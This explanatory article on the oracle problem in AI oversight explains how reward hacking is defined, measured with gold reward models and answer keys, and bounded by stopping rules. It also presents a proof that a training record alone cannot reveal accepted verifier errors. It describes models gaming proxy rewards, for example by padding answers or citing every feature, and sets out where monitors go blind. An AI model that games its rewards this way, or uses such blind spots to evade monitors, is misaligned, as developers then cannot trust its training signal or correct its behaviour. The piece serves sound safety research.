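# The oracle problem in oversight: detecting misaligned behaviour without access to the true objective

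## What the oracle problem is

The oracle problem is the difficulty of deciding whether a system's output is correct when there is no independent source of the right answer. Software testers named it and have worked on it since the late 1970s. People who oversee AI systems face a version of it when they try to tell whether a system is doing what its designers wanted or only what they measured. Many methods for detecting misaligned behaviour directly compare what the designers wanted with what they measured. Researchers can make this comparison in an experiment because they wrote down the right answer beforehand. A company usually cannot make it for a system it has released to the public, because it has no direct way to measure what people wanted from the system.

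An oracle, in the software-testing sense used here, is a source that settles whether a given output is correct. Some writing on AI safety uses the same word for an AI that answers questions, which is a different subject.

### Programs with no right answer to check against

Every software test has an input, a program, an output and a test oracle, which is some means of deciding whether the output is right. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Suppose the tester runs it on 1900 and it returns "false". That is correct, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400, but the tester needs an oracle to know this.

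Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by the computer scientist William Howden. Under Howden's 1981 definition, which Michael Bolton quotes on his testing blog DevelopSense, an oracle can be a table, a hand calculation, a simulation or even an informal description of the requirements. It must be external to the program, and a tester must be able to check output against it.

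The output of a leap-year program is easy to check, but other programs have no oracle at all. Sometimes this is because the program was written to find an answer that nobody knew. Elaine Weyuker, another early theorist of testing, described such programs as "written in order to determine the answer in the first place" (quoted by Barr and colleagues).

Testers have partial workarounds for this problem. One is the pseudo-oracle, proposed by Davis and Weyuker, in which a second team independently writes its own version of the program. If the versions disagree, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both teams can make the same mistake. It is weaker still when one language model writes all the versions and their consensus serves as the expected answer. Mughal and Bilal rank this recent practice lowest on their scale of independence.

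Metamorphic testing checks whether a program's outputs are related in the way they should be, without requiring the tester to know the right answer. Suppose a program computes sin x to a hundred digits, and the tester does not know sin 1.234 to that precision. Because sin(π − x) = sin x, the tester can run the program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234 (about 1.9076) and compare the outputs. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. Testers have used the same method on web search engines, where nobody can list the correct results for a query but the results of related queries should be consistent. AI researchers now run similar perturbation tests on AI evaluators.

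A correct program must satisfy the relation, but many incorrect programs do too. A program that returned 0 for every input would pass, as would one that returned exactly twice the sine. The tester can add a second requirement, that no output may exceed 1 in absolute value, which rules out the doubled sine but not the zeros. Each new relation excludes some wrong programs, but somebody has to know enough about sines to think of it.

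All these substitutes fall short of what Barr and colleagues call the ground truth, G, an oracle that covers every case and is always right. They write that G "cannot be known in all but the most trivial cases". A practical oracle D is sound if G accepts everything that D accepts, and complete if D accepts everything that G accepts. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, a miss is a faulty program that passes (D is unsound), and a false alarm is a good program that fails (D is incomplete). Bolton argues on DevelopSense that every oracle is fallible, so testers should use oracles to recognise problems and never to certify that a program is correct.

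### True objective, proxy reward and reward hacking

A developer who trains an AI system by reinforcement learning scores its behaviour and adjusts the system towards behaviour that scores higher. The score ought to track what the developer wants, such as working code or a clean house. This is the true objective, R*. It corresponds to G and has the same defect, which is that it does not exist as a number in deployment.

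The proxy reward is the score that the developer can compute. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that it usually comes from human annotations, labels from another AI model, or programmatic verifiers. A verifier is an automated check, such as a test suite, that accepts or rejects an output. An accepted error is a wrong output that the verifier accepts, which a software tester would call a miss. According to the paper, developers use proxies because true human preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe.

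Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while failing the true objective. In one well-known case a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups and never followed the track. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), cite it on their first page and then give what they describe as the first formal definition of the phenomenon. It needs two pieces of notation. A policy, π, is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and J(π) is the total reward that the policy collects on average. A proxy is hackable with respect to the true reward if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

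J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

A move from π to π′ then raises the score and lowers the thing that the score stood for.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, so each clean room is worth 1. The proxy gives credit only for the attic.

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
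| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |

Training to increase the proxy favours a robot that cleans one room over one that cleans two. If the proxy gives credit for the attic and the bedroom, none of the robot's fixed plans scores higher on the proxy than another while cleaning fewer rooms. The proxy is therefore unhackable over those plans, even though it leaves out the kitchen.

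That second proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act partly at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a system may use any policy, including partly random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies as equal. Suppose one version of the robot always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one day in five. It earns 1.2 on the proxy, and its work is worth 1.2. Another version cleans the attic and the kitchen every day. It earns 1 on the proxy, and its work is worth 2. The proxy therefore ranks the first version higher, even though its work is worth less.

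Another of their variations matters more for detection. The proxy gives 1 point for every room, while the owner privately values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. Among fixed plans, this proxy is unhackable. If the owner instead values the kitchen at 3, the same proxy becomes hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 on the proxy and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. A developer who does not know whether the owner values the kitchen at 2 or 3 cannot tell whether the proxy is hackable, because the definition, though exact, cannot be applied without R*.

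The definition is also strict, arguably too strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. A bad pair of policies may exist without training ever leading from one to the other. The definition even counts pairs where the neglected policy is very good but far out of reach. Their example is a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Optimisation could exploit a hackable proxy, but whether it does so in a given system is an empirical question, so developers need detectors.

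### Four stages at which a detector can use the truth

Designers can use ground truth when they build a detector, when they set its alarm threshold, when they score it in a study, and each time it runs. People often say a detector works "without ground truth" when they mean that ground truth is missing at only one of these stages.

Building a test usually requires some knowledge of which behaviour is correct. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses difference-in-means probes. To make one, researchers average a model's internal activations over examples of hacking, then subtract the average over honest examples. The result is a direction, and new activations that lie far along it are suspect. Someone must first label the examples as hacking or honest. The sine test also relied on human knowledge, because a person used what they knew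 about sines to choose the relation.

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody must decide what score should raise an alarm. In the probe work, the researchers steer the model away from hacking only when its activity passes a set threshold. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a judge model grades each response from 0 to 10 for how strongly it exhibits hacking, and a 3 means it has minor elements that seem tailored to the evaluation. Whether a 3 should raise an alarm depends on how many honest responses also get a 3, and counting those requires responses already known to be honest.

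Suppose researchers test a judge on 900 honest responses and 100 hacked ones. With an alarm threshold of 5, it catches 90 of the hacks and wrongly flags 45 honest responses, a false-positive rate of 5%, so two-thirds of its alarms are genuine. The system then goes into use, where only 1 response in 100 is a hack. Even if both rates carry over perfectly, 10,000 responses now produce 90 genuine alarms and 495 false ones. The judge can run without ground-truth labels, but the threshold that made it useful in the study was chosen using a labelled mixture that doesn't resemble deployment. A team with no labels can still set the threshold by its review budget, for example by reviewing the 50 highest-scoring responses each day, but it won't know how many hacks score lower.

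Scoring a detector means finding out how often it is wrong. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this scoring from running the detector. Across six training runs, the detectors had access to prompts, outputs, training steps and rubrics, and some also had the visible proxy score. None had the privileged information the researchers had used to determine when hacking began. The researchers used that reference afterwards to measure how many steps each detector's estimate was from the actual onset. Fixed monitors that read the model's reasoning failed to trigger on three of the six runs, which would have looked like an absence of hacking without the reference.

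Researchers get such references in different ways. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants hacks in the environment whose use a program can verify. This makes the count exact for the planted hacks, but doesn't show how well a detector would do on hacks that nobody planted. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking, the researchers manually reviewed every problem that any of their language-model judges or automated tests had flagged, and assumed that the rest were clean. This gives a verified false-positive rate for each method, but only a lower bound on how much hacking took place, since a hack that every method missed was counted as clean.

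Software testing also has a weakness in how it evaluates oracles. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of test oracles that involve language models and found that researchers mostly judge an oracle by how closely it resembles one they already trust, and less often by whether it catches planted faults. Just over half of the oracles work without a specification of what the program should do. Mughal and Bilal advise asking what one could point to in defence of any such oracle's verdict, and the same question applies to AI detectors.

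The need for truth at run time is different in kind. Wang and colleagues define the proxy gap for an input x and an output y as

Δ(x, y) = R*(x, y) − R̃(x, y),

where R̃ is the proxy reward. A program that computed Δ for every output and raised an alarm when the proxy ran far ahead of R* would make an excellent detector of reward hacking. It is oracle-dependent: it takes the true objective as an input each time it runs, and where nobody can supply that input it produces nothing. An oracle-free detector runs without it, however much truth its designers spent beforehand. Such a detector can at least operate in deployment. Whether anyone should believe it depends on how well the labels behind its threshold and its published error rates match the behaviour it now faces.

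### Why the missing objective is the danger

Skalse and colleagues sketch a typical case of reward hacking as two curves over training time, one for the true reward and one for the proxy. Both rise at first, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Earlier experiments by Ibarz and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues produced real curves of this shape, though in some the true reward collapsed suddenly instead of declining gradually. Pan and colleagues saw hacking in five of the nine settings they tried.

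A developer who could see both curves would be in little danger. They could simply discard the proxy and train on R* itself or, if that were technically awkward, stop training when R* peaked. At the very least, they would notice the hack and wouldn't release the system believing that it worked. Reward hacking becomes dangerous when the developer can see only the proxy curve, because that curve rises for both a hack and a real improvement.

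Reward hacking is a danger because the developer lacks the true objective, R*. A detector that needs R* therefore works only where the developer could have managed without the detector. It can still be useful in the laboratory, where researchers learn a great deal about how hacking develops by tracking both the proxy reward and R*. But its success there is no evidence that anyone could detect the same hack in deployment.

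This argument is a little hasty, because it treats "nobody can read R* at every step" as if it meant "nobody can read R*". In many cases people can find out whether an output is correct, but only for a small number of outputs. A senior engineer, for example, might need a day to establish whether a piece of code does what the client wanted. Nobody can spend a day on each of a million training episodes, so R* is useless as a training signal, but fifty such checks a month are feasible. A labour-intensive check of this kind, which reveals whether one particular output is correct, is called an audit, and the objection is that audits may be enough.

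Random audits can detect frequent hacks. If a share p of outputs are hacks and the developer audits n outputs at random, the chance of finding at least one hack is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With one hack in 100 outputs, 300 audits have about a 95% chance of finding one. Reinforcement learning makes detection easier because it reinforces whatever scored well, and so tends to turn a rare successful hack into a common one. Periodic audits can also approximate the missing curve of the true objective, R*, over training. Ten readings during a training run would reveal a slow decline, though a sudden collapse could go unnoticed until the next reading.

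Spot checks are much less likely to catch rare hacks. If one output in 10,000 is a hack, the same 300 audits have a 3% chance of finding one, and the developer would need about 30,000 audits to get back to a 95% chance. If the rare hack is also the one that does serious harm, spot checks that find nothing provide very little reassurance.

The objection also assumes that an audit reveals the truth. Whether it does depends on which complaint about human preferences applies. If the truth is expensive to obtain, more money helps. If judgements are noisy, several auditors can assess the same output and average their verdicts. But if the truth is hard to observe, so that even experts given a week cannot distinguish a sound result from a convincing fake, the audit is only a second, more expensive proxy. An audit can also become a proxy when developers feed its results back into training, because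 they are then optimising the system against the auditor, and the system can be rewarded for any flaw the auditor overlooks.

The original argument holds only in a narrower form, which is that no detector that needs R* for every case it judges can run in deployment. Where real audits are possible, developers can use them to set an oracle-free detector's threshold and measure its errors on the behaviour it actually faces. Some of these audits must cover a random sample of the cases the detector did not flag, because that is where all its misses are. Reading the logs more closely cannot replace these audits, because a proof shows that a training record cannot by itself reveal accepted errors.

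## Gold reward models: measuring hacking with the true objective in hand

Human audits are too expensive to use for plotting the true objective across a whole training run. As a cheaper substitute, researchers can use a large reward model (a model that scores responses), called the gold reward model. They treat its scores as the truth and study how a smaller reward model's scores drift away from them. The gold reward model may be wrong about what people want, but its scores are correct by definition within the experiment.

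### The 2022 experiment

Developers usually train a chat assistant by having people compare pairs of responses, training a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and optimising the assistant against that reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), working at OpenAI with models of the GPT-3 series, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimised a policy against a proxy alone, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

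They optimised the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the assistant unchanged, generates n responses to a prompt and selects the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning trains the assistant to produce high-scoring responses.

To compare the two scores at different strengths of optimisation, the researchers needed a measure of how much optimisation had taken place. They used the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised policy's distribution of responses has moved from the starting policy's and is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n it depends only on n, as log n − (n − 1)/n. Taking the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives about 10. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

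R_bon(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold score climbs at first, and β sets how soon it turns down. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000. Only then did they run the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the results agreed with the formula's prediction.

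*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train an assistant directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. In place of a gold score, it used how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the one in the dataset.

### Where the gold score peaks

Take best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.1. The slope of the gold curve is α − 2βd, which reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 5. The gold score there is 5 × (1 − 0.5) = 2.5, and by d = 10 the whole gain has gone. (The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. Reaching d = 5 by best-of-n would take about 200 billion samples for each prompt.)

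Now suppose that β is really 0.2.

| d | Gold score if β = 0.1 | Gold score if β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 1.88 | −3.75 |

The peak moves to d = 2.5, and a developer who still stops at 5 gains nothing from the optimisation. With reinforcement learning, the peak is even more sensitive to β. It lies at d = exp(α/β − 1), so with α = 1, reducing β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from about 2.7 to about 4.5.

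A developer without gold scores knows d and can plot the proxy score against it, but can't get β from that plot. Gao and colleagues also tried to model the proxy scores but never found a satisfactory fit. The proxy scores seemed to keep rising, roughly in a straight line, at distances where the gold scores had turned down. When the researchers fitted the same formulas to the proxy scores anyway, β came out much lower than it did for the gold scores, so a developer who used that fit to decide when to stop would stop far too late.

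Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point, but this safeguard has the same gap. In this experiment, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping early would have, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Developers still have to choose the size of the penalty, and the right size depends on where the gold score peaks.

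Measuring gold scores also helped to explain why they rise to a peak and then fall. Suppose the proxy were the gold score plus random noise that varied as much as quality does. Selecting high proxy scores would then partly select lucky noise, and only about half of each proxy gain would be real. The gold score would still keep rising, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers tend to be better among ordinary answers, a proxy can learn to reward length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than anybody wants.

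### A divergence metric that needs the answer key

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used an answer key instead of a gold model. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. Their proxy reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, and ignored whether the answer was correct. The true reward was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. They logged the true reward throughout but never trained on it.

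They defined two measures of hacking. The Goodhart Divergence Metric takes its name from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a rolling window of recent outputs, and it should sit near 1 when the proxy is healthy. The regret gap at step t is

RG(t) = [P(t) − P(0)] − c[T(t) − T(0)],

where P and T are the smoothed proxy and true rewards and c converts units of one into units of the other. At the end of training the correlation stood at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the regret gap at 1.097. The model had gained about 1.1 units of proxy reward with no matching gain in correctness. On 320 test questions its accuracy fell from 0.500 to 0.072.

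Both measures take T as an input, so both are oracle-dependent detectors. Without T, the correlation cannot be computed, and the rise in proxy reward is the only part of the regret gap that can still be measured.

The regret gap also requires a calibration period in which proxy and true reward move together. Sahoo and Shenk assume this holds for the first tenth of training, where they fit c. Their own checkpoints cast doubt on this assumption, because accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the proxy rose. If hacking begins during the calibration period, c can absorb some of it as normal behaviour.

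They also tried the Confidence Theater Score, which measures how lawyerly a response looks and needs no answer key. The score rose from 0.836 to 0.982 and clustered near its maximum, where it could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones. It mostly tracked length, which the proxy also rewarded.

Yet a much cruder check would have caught this failure. The share of responses containing a properly formatted answer fell from 0.900 to 0.109, and counting answer lines takes no legal knowledge. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, but the responses had grown until they hit a limit of 256 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in). Sahoo and Shenk cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or reached the limit before giving one, and they trained only one run. In either case, the count works here only because formatted answers became rarer. It would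 miss a model that wrote the same padded essays but ended each with a wrong "Yes".

### An objective that a program can compute exactly

Answer keys can check a model's final answer but not its reasons. To check the reasons exactly as well, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used access policies, the rules by which software allows or blocks a request. Each policy depends on ten features of a request, such as the tool, the user's role and the target. These features combine into 124,416 possible contexts, few enough for a program to go through them all.

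The program can therefore work out which features settled a decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision regardless of the other features, and minimal if dropping any feature would make it insufficient. For example, if being logged out is enough for a policy to block a user's request, an explanation that cites only the login status is exactly right. The true reward combines precision (the share of cited features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal sufficient set that the model cited), and subtracts penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision.

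One proxy checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. A model that cites all ten features always passes, because the ten include the one that matters. In the login example, its precision would be 0.1 and its combined true score about 0.18.

Models with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the proxy during training. In the main run, the proxy score ended at 0.940 on held-out cases while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the number of features cited per explanation rose from about 6 to 7.5. Two control runs trained on the exact reward raised faithfulness from the same starting point to 0.838 and 0.905, so the model was capable of learning the faithful behaviour.

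Other faulty verifiers had different effects. One that checked only the allow-or-block decision gave nearly every response full marks, so the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps. Random errors in reading the citations weakened the training signal, and at an error rate of 15% the model finished below its starting point. A verifier that used an outdated policy did little harm, because it still ranked good explanations above bad ones even when its scores were wrong.

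Arunkumar and colleagues could predict much of this by auditing the verifier before training. They wrote explanations of known quality, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones, and measured how often the verifier scored the worse of two explanations higher. This rate, which they call the selection error, was 0.504 for the decision-only verifier, no better than chance, and 0.208 for the sufficiency check. They also recorded whether the verifier tended to score too high or too low, and ran a short pilot to see how often its scores were all the same. Together, these measurements predicted which kind of failure a run would show. Verifiers that misranked explanations and scored them too generously led to padding.

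In the first set of runs, the size of the damage followed a formula based on the selection error, but the researchers had fitted that formula after seeing the results. When they repeated the work with different software and models, the sufficiency check caused damage in all ten runs, clearly in seven. But the loss relative to the exact-reward control was only between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original setting. Several planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

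This audit uses the ground truth only before training starts, which makes it far more practical than a formula that needs R* at every step. It still needs sample explanations whose order of quality is known. Here the exact program ranked them, but elsewhere experts would have to. The samples must also include the trick that the model will later find, and this set included padding because the researchers had thought of it.

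Even the exact objective worked less well on new data. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real published policies, the padding model got the highest combined score, 0.779, although its precision was tied for the lowest. The program computed the objective without error, but on these policies the formula people had chosen favoured citing nearly everything, which they had meant to discourage.

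### Stopping early without the true score

Even if nobody can see where the true reward peaks, a developer might still stop optimising at a point that is safe for every true reward they consider plausible. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives such a stopping rule geometrically.

A reward function assigns a number to every action in every situation, so we can draw it as an arrow in a space with one axis for each action-situation pair. A policy is a point in the same space, placed according to how often it takes each action in each situation. The available policies fill a solid with flat faces. Training on the proxy reward moves the point along the proxy's arrow until it hits a face, then along that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If the proxy and true arrows are less than 90° apart, the first stretch raises both rewards.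 Each later stretch turns further from the proxy's arrow, and one of them may lower the true reward.

Suppose the developer knows that the two arrows are at most θ apart. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy's arrow, the true arrow could be as much as φ + θ from the direction of travel. Once that sum passes 90°, the true reward may be falling. The developer should therefore stop when φ exceeds 90° − θ, which is when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's arrow. With θ = 30° and an arrow of length 1, that means stopping when the gain per unit of distance drops below 0.5.

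The rule can be applied during training without access to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues tested it in small simulated worlds, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states, where they could compute everything. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments without the rule, and in none when the rule was used with the correct θ. But because the rule guards against the worst case, it often stopped runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

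θ is now the only information about the true reward that the rule uses. If the developer assumes 30° and the real angle is 50°, training should stop once φ passes 40°, but the rule lets it run to 60°, and the true reward may be falling throughout those extra 20°. Karwowski and colleagues concede that too small a θ can lead to an outcome as bad as having no rule. Too large a θ is safe but stops training earlier than necessary, and at 90° the developer can't train at all.

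They suggest estimating the angle θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or directly from expensive expert judgements of the true reward. The second approach is a reasonable use of audits, but it is hard to choose which cases to audit. The angle depends on the reward in every situation a policy could reach, and optimisation may lead to situations that the current system almost never enters. Experts who judge only the current system's behaviour could find close agreement between the proxy and the true reward, and report an angle that is much too small.

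The amount of preference data offers another way to set a limit. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They proved, in a simplified model of the problem, that the gain in gold reward can't exceed roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where K is the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ the spread of quality among responses, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Their advice is to let K grow in step with log(pM), since a larger budget only adds risk. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

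A developer can count comparisons, which is an advantage over the angle, which is unknown. But the theorem assumes that each comparison reflects the true reward, apart from random error. The formula would give the same result for ten thousand comparisons from labellers who consistently prefer confident-sounding mistakes as for ten thousand good ones. Aouad and colleagues describe the gold reward in the real problem as one "that is never observed", and although their formula limits the gain, a developer can't use it to detect whether a particular run has started to go wrong.

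### Why the curves cannot serve as alarms

In these experiments, reward hacking appears under controlled conditions in both language models and toy worlds, so it is hard to dismiss as a quirk of badly built games. It often follows a period of real improvement, which means that a good audit result early in training is weak evidence of how the model will behave at the end. But it is not inevitable. Most of Karwowski and colleagues' simulated runs showed no fall in true reward, and a proxy with wrong scores can be harmless if it ranks outcomes correctly. Researchers could establish these findings only because they could measure the true reward as well as the proxy.

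A company with its own large reward models could run its best one as a monitor while training against a smaller one. This is worth doing because it would expose errors that the smaller model makes and the larger one doesn't. But the larger model would then be a second proxy, like the pseudo-oracle in software testing, and would have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues name the mismatch between gold labels and what people actually intend as the main thing their experiment leaves out. They also note that reward models' scores may be substantially correlated with one another.

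A laboratory could also borrow the constants from an earlier experiment. β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, so the laboratory could fit it on small models and extrapolate. The stopping rule would then need no gold scores, but it would assume that the new system exploits its proxy in the same way as the old ones. Gao and colleagues advise caution because their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and stronger ones might break the trend. A developer could check the assumption with fresh correctness audits, or use a monitor designed to work without the true score. The gold curve cannot test the assumption, because any wrong answer that both the proxy and the gold model score highly raises both curves.

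## The proof that a training record cannot reveal accepted errors

A developer without a gold model still has the training record, which holds every prompt, answer and score and every change to the model's parameters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that reward hacking need not leave any trace in this record. The record of a run in which every accepted answer is right can be identical to the record of a run in which many are wrong, so a monitor needs information from outside the record to tell the two runs apart.

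### What the verifier leaves open

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a common way to train language models on mathematics and code. The model answers a prompt x with a response y, and a verifier returns R(x, y), which is 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. A separate quantity, c(x, y), is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Here R is the proxy reward, and c serves as the true objective, R*.

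Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier accepts every correct answer, so its only mistakes are accepted errors (R = 1 but c = 0). They count every accepted error as a hack, whatever its cause. Let p_G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer and p_H the probability that it gives an accepted error. The verifier accepts a share p = p_G + p_H of all answers, and a share q = p_H/p of the accepted answers is wrong.

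A model that is correct 50% of the time and produces accepted errors 30% of the time has p = 0.8 and q = 0.375. A model that is correct 80% of the time and produces no accepted errors also has p = 0.8. Training raises p and gives both models the same average reward.

Someone who sees only the verifier's decisions knows that every rejected answer is wrong but not whether any accepted answer is right. Any way of marking the accepted answers right or wrong is consistent with those decisions. Each marking is a correctness assignment compatible with the verifier, and Moya and colleagues write C_R for the set of these assignments. With ten accepted answers, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

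### Why no monitor can detect the errors

Suppose the verifier would accept ten particular answers. All ten are right under one compatible assignment, but answers 3, 6 and 8 are wrong under another. Imagine two worlds, one for each assignment, in which the developer runs the same training procedure from the same starting model with the same random numbers.

1. The starting models are identical, so they receive the same prompt and give the same answer.
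2. The verifier gives that answer the same reward in both worlds, because R depends on the prompt and the answer but not on c.
3. The rewards match, so the training procedure makes the same update to both models.
4. The models are therefore still identical at the next step, and the same reasoning applies again for as long as training lasts.

The two records are identical, so a monitor (any program that reads the record and either raises an alarm or stays silent) must do the same thing in both worlds. If it stays silent, it misses the three errors in one world, and if it raises an alarm, the alarm is false in the other, where all ten answers are right.

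Adding randomness to the training or the monitor does not help the monitor detect accepted errors, because the random numbers carry no information about which answers are correct. Averaged over the random numbers, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm in 90% of runs with three wrong answers also raises one in 90% of runs with no wrong answers.

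In the proof, the record can contain anything that training computes, including parameters, probabilities and gradients. The proof therefore applies to statistics such as the slope of the proxy curve or the KL divergence from the starting model. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, because step 2 holds for every new answer.

### Finding errors, or reducing them without finding them

Suppose the developer learns from another source that some of the ten answers are wrong. The developer no longer has to detect whether there are errors, but still has to find them. Consider one assignment in which only answers 3, 6 and 8 are wrong, and another in which only those three are right. Both fit the verifier and contain errors, and training produces the same record under both, so the record cannot show which answers are wrong.

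The monitor therefore gives the same verdict on answer 3 under both assignments, and that verdict is wrong under one of them. Its error probabilities under the two assignments add up to 1, so under at least one of them it is wrong at least half the time, which is no better than a coin toss.

Knowing exactly how many errors there are doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. If the developer knows that exactly three of the ten answers are wrong, there are still 120 possible sets of three. Answer 3 is in some of these sets and not in others, and the record gives no reason to prefer any of them. A monitor that labelled all ten answers correct would be right about seven but find no errors.

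Reducing the errors without identifying them would require what Moya and colleagues call selective control, in which p_H falls while p_G holds steady or rises. A controller that works from the record alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose an adjustment to training moves probability from answers 3, 6 and 8 to the other seven. If those three are the wrong ones, the adjustment does what the developer wants. Under the swapped assignment, it makes correct answers less likely and errors more likely. The controller makes the same adjustment in both cases because the record is the same.

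Knowing that exactly three of the ten answers are wrong would still not let the controller make an adjustment that is safe whichever three they are. Such an adjustment would have to lower the total probability of every possible trio without lowering the total probability of the other seven answers. These conditions contradict each other because, averaged over all trios, the first implies that the total probability of the ten answers falls and the second implies that it does not.

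This limit also applies to the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, which cannot favour correct answers over accepted errors because it doesn't depend on c. If the current model favours correct answers more strongly than the starting model did, the penalty brings errors back by pulling the current model towards the starting one.

Moya and colleagues tried a different penalty, on the size of the reward gradient, in a contextual bandit, a simple setting in which the system sees a prompt, picks one response from a fixed list and receives a reward. The verifier accepted two groups of responses, A and B. With no penalty, training moved probability from A to B at every recorded moment, which is good if B is the correct group and bad if A is. With the heaviest penalty, training lowered B's probability without lowering A's at fewer than a quarter of the recorded moments on average,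 and it never lowered A's without lowering B's. A developer could tune the penalty to favour the correct group only if they already knew which group that was.

### When the error share grows

Errors need not increase, though. In the simplest case, a model chooses among three answers, one correct, one an accepted error and one rejected, and training adjusts a separate number for each. Let p_H be the probability of the accepted error, p_G the probability of the correct answer, and p their sum. The logarithm of p_H/p_G then changes at the rate (1 − p)(p_H − p_G), so the more common accepted answer becomes even more common relative to the other. If the model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the accepted error 20% of the time, the rate is 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08, and the error's share of accepted answers falls.

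A language model uses the same parameters for all its answers, so training on one answer affects others. Moya and colleagues describe this with an average score for each group, written s_G for correct answers, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected answers. Each score is the direction in which a small change to the parameters most increases the logarithm of that group's probability. The rate of change of log(p_H/p_G) is then

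p(1 − p) [ (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² ].

The product (s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the change that makes the model prefer correct answers to rejected ones also makes it prefer errors to correct answers. For example, as a model learns to write code that passes tests, it may also become more likely to write code that does nothing except pass them. When leakage is negative, learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones weakens the model's preference for errors over correct answers.

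The other term, q‖s_H − s_G‖², is the hack bias. Accepted errors earn reward, so training reinforces them in proportion to their share of accepted answers. This term is never negative, and it grows with q if the scores stay the same, so a rise in the error share can cause a further rise.

In the three-answer example, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so errors gain ground once they make up more than half of accepted answers. In the bandit experiments, where responses shared parameters, the starting values were −1 and 4q, which lowered the threshold to a quarter. The verifier's reward rose in all three of these runs:

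| Initial error share q | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose throughout |
| 0.3 | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
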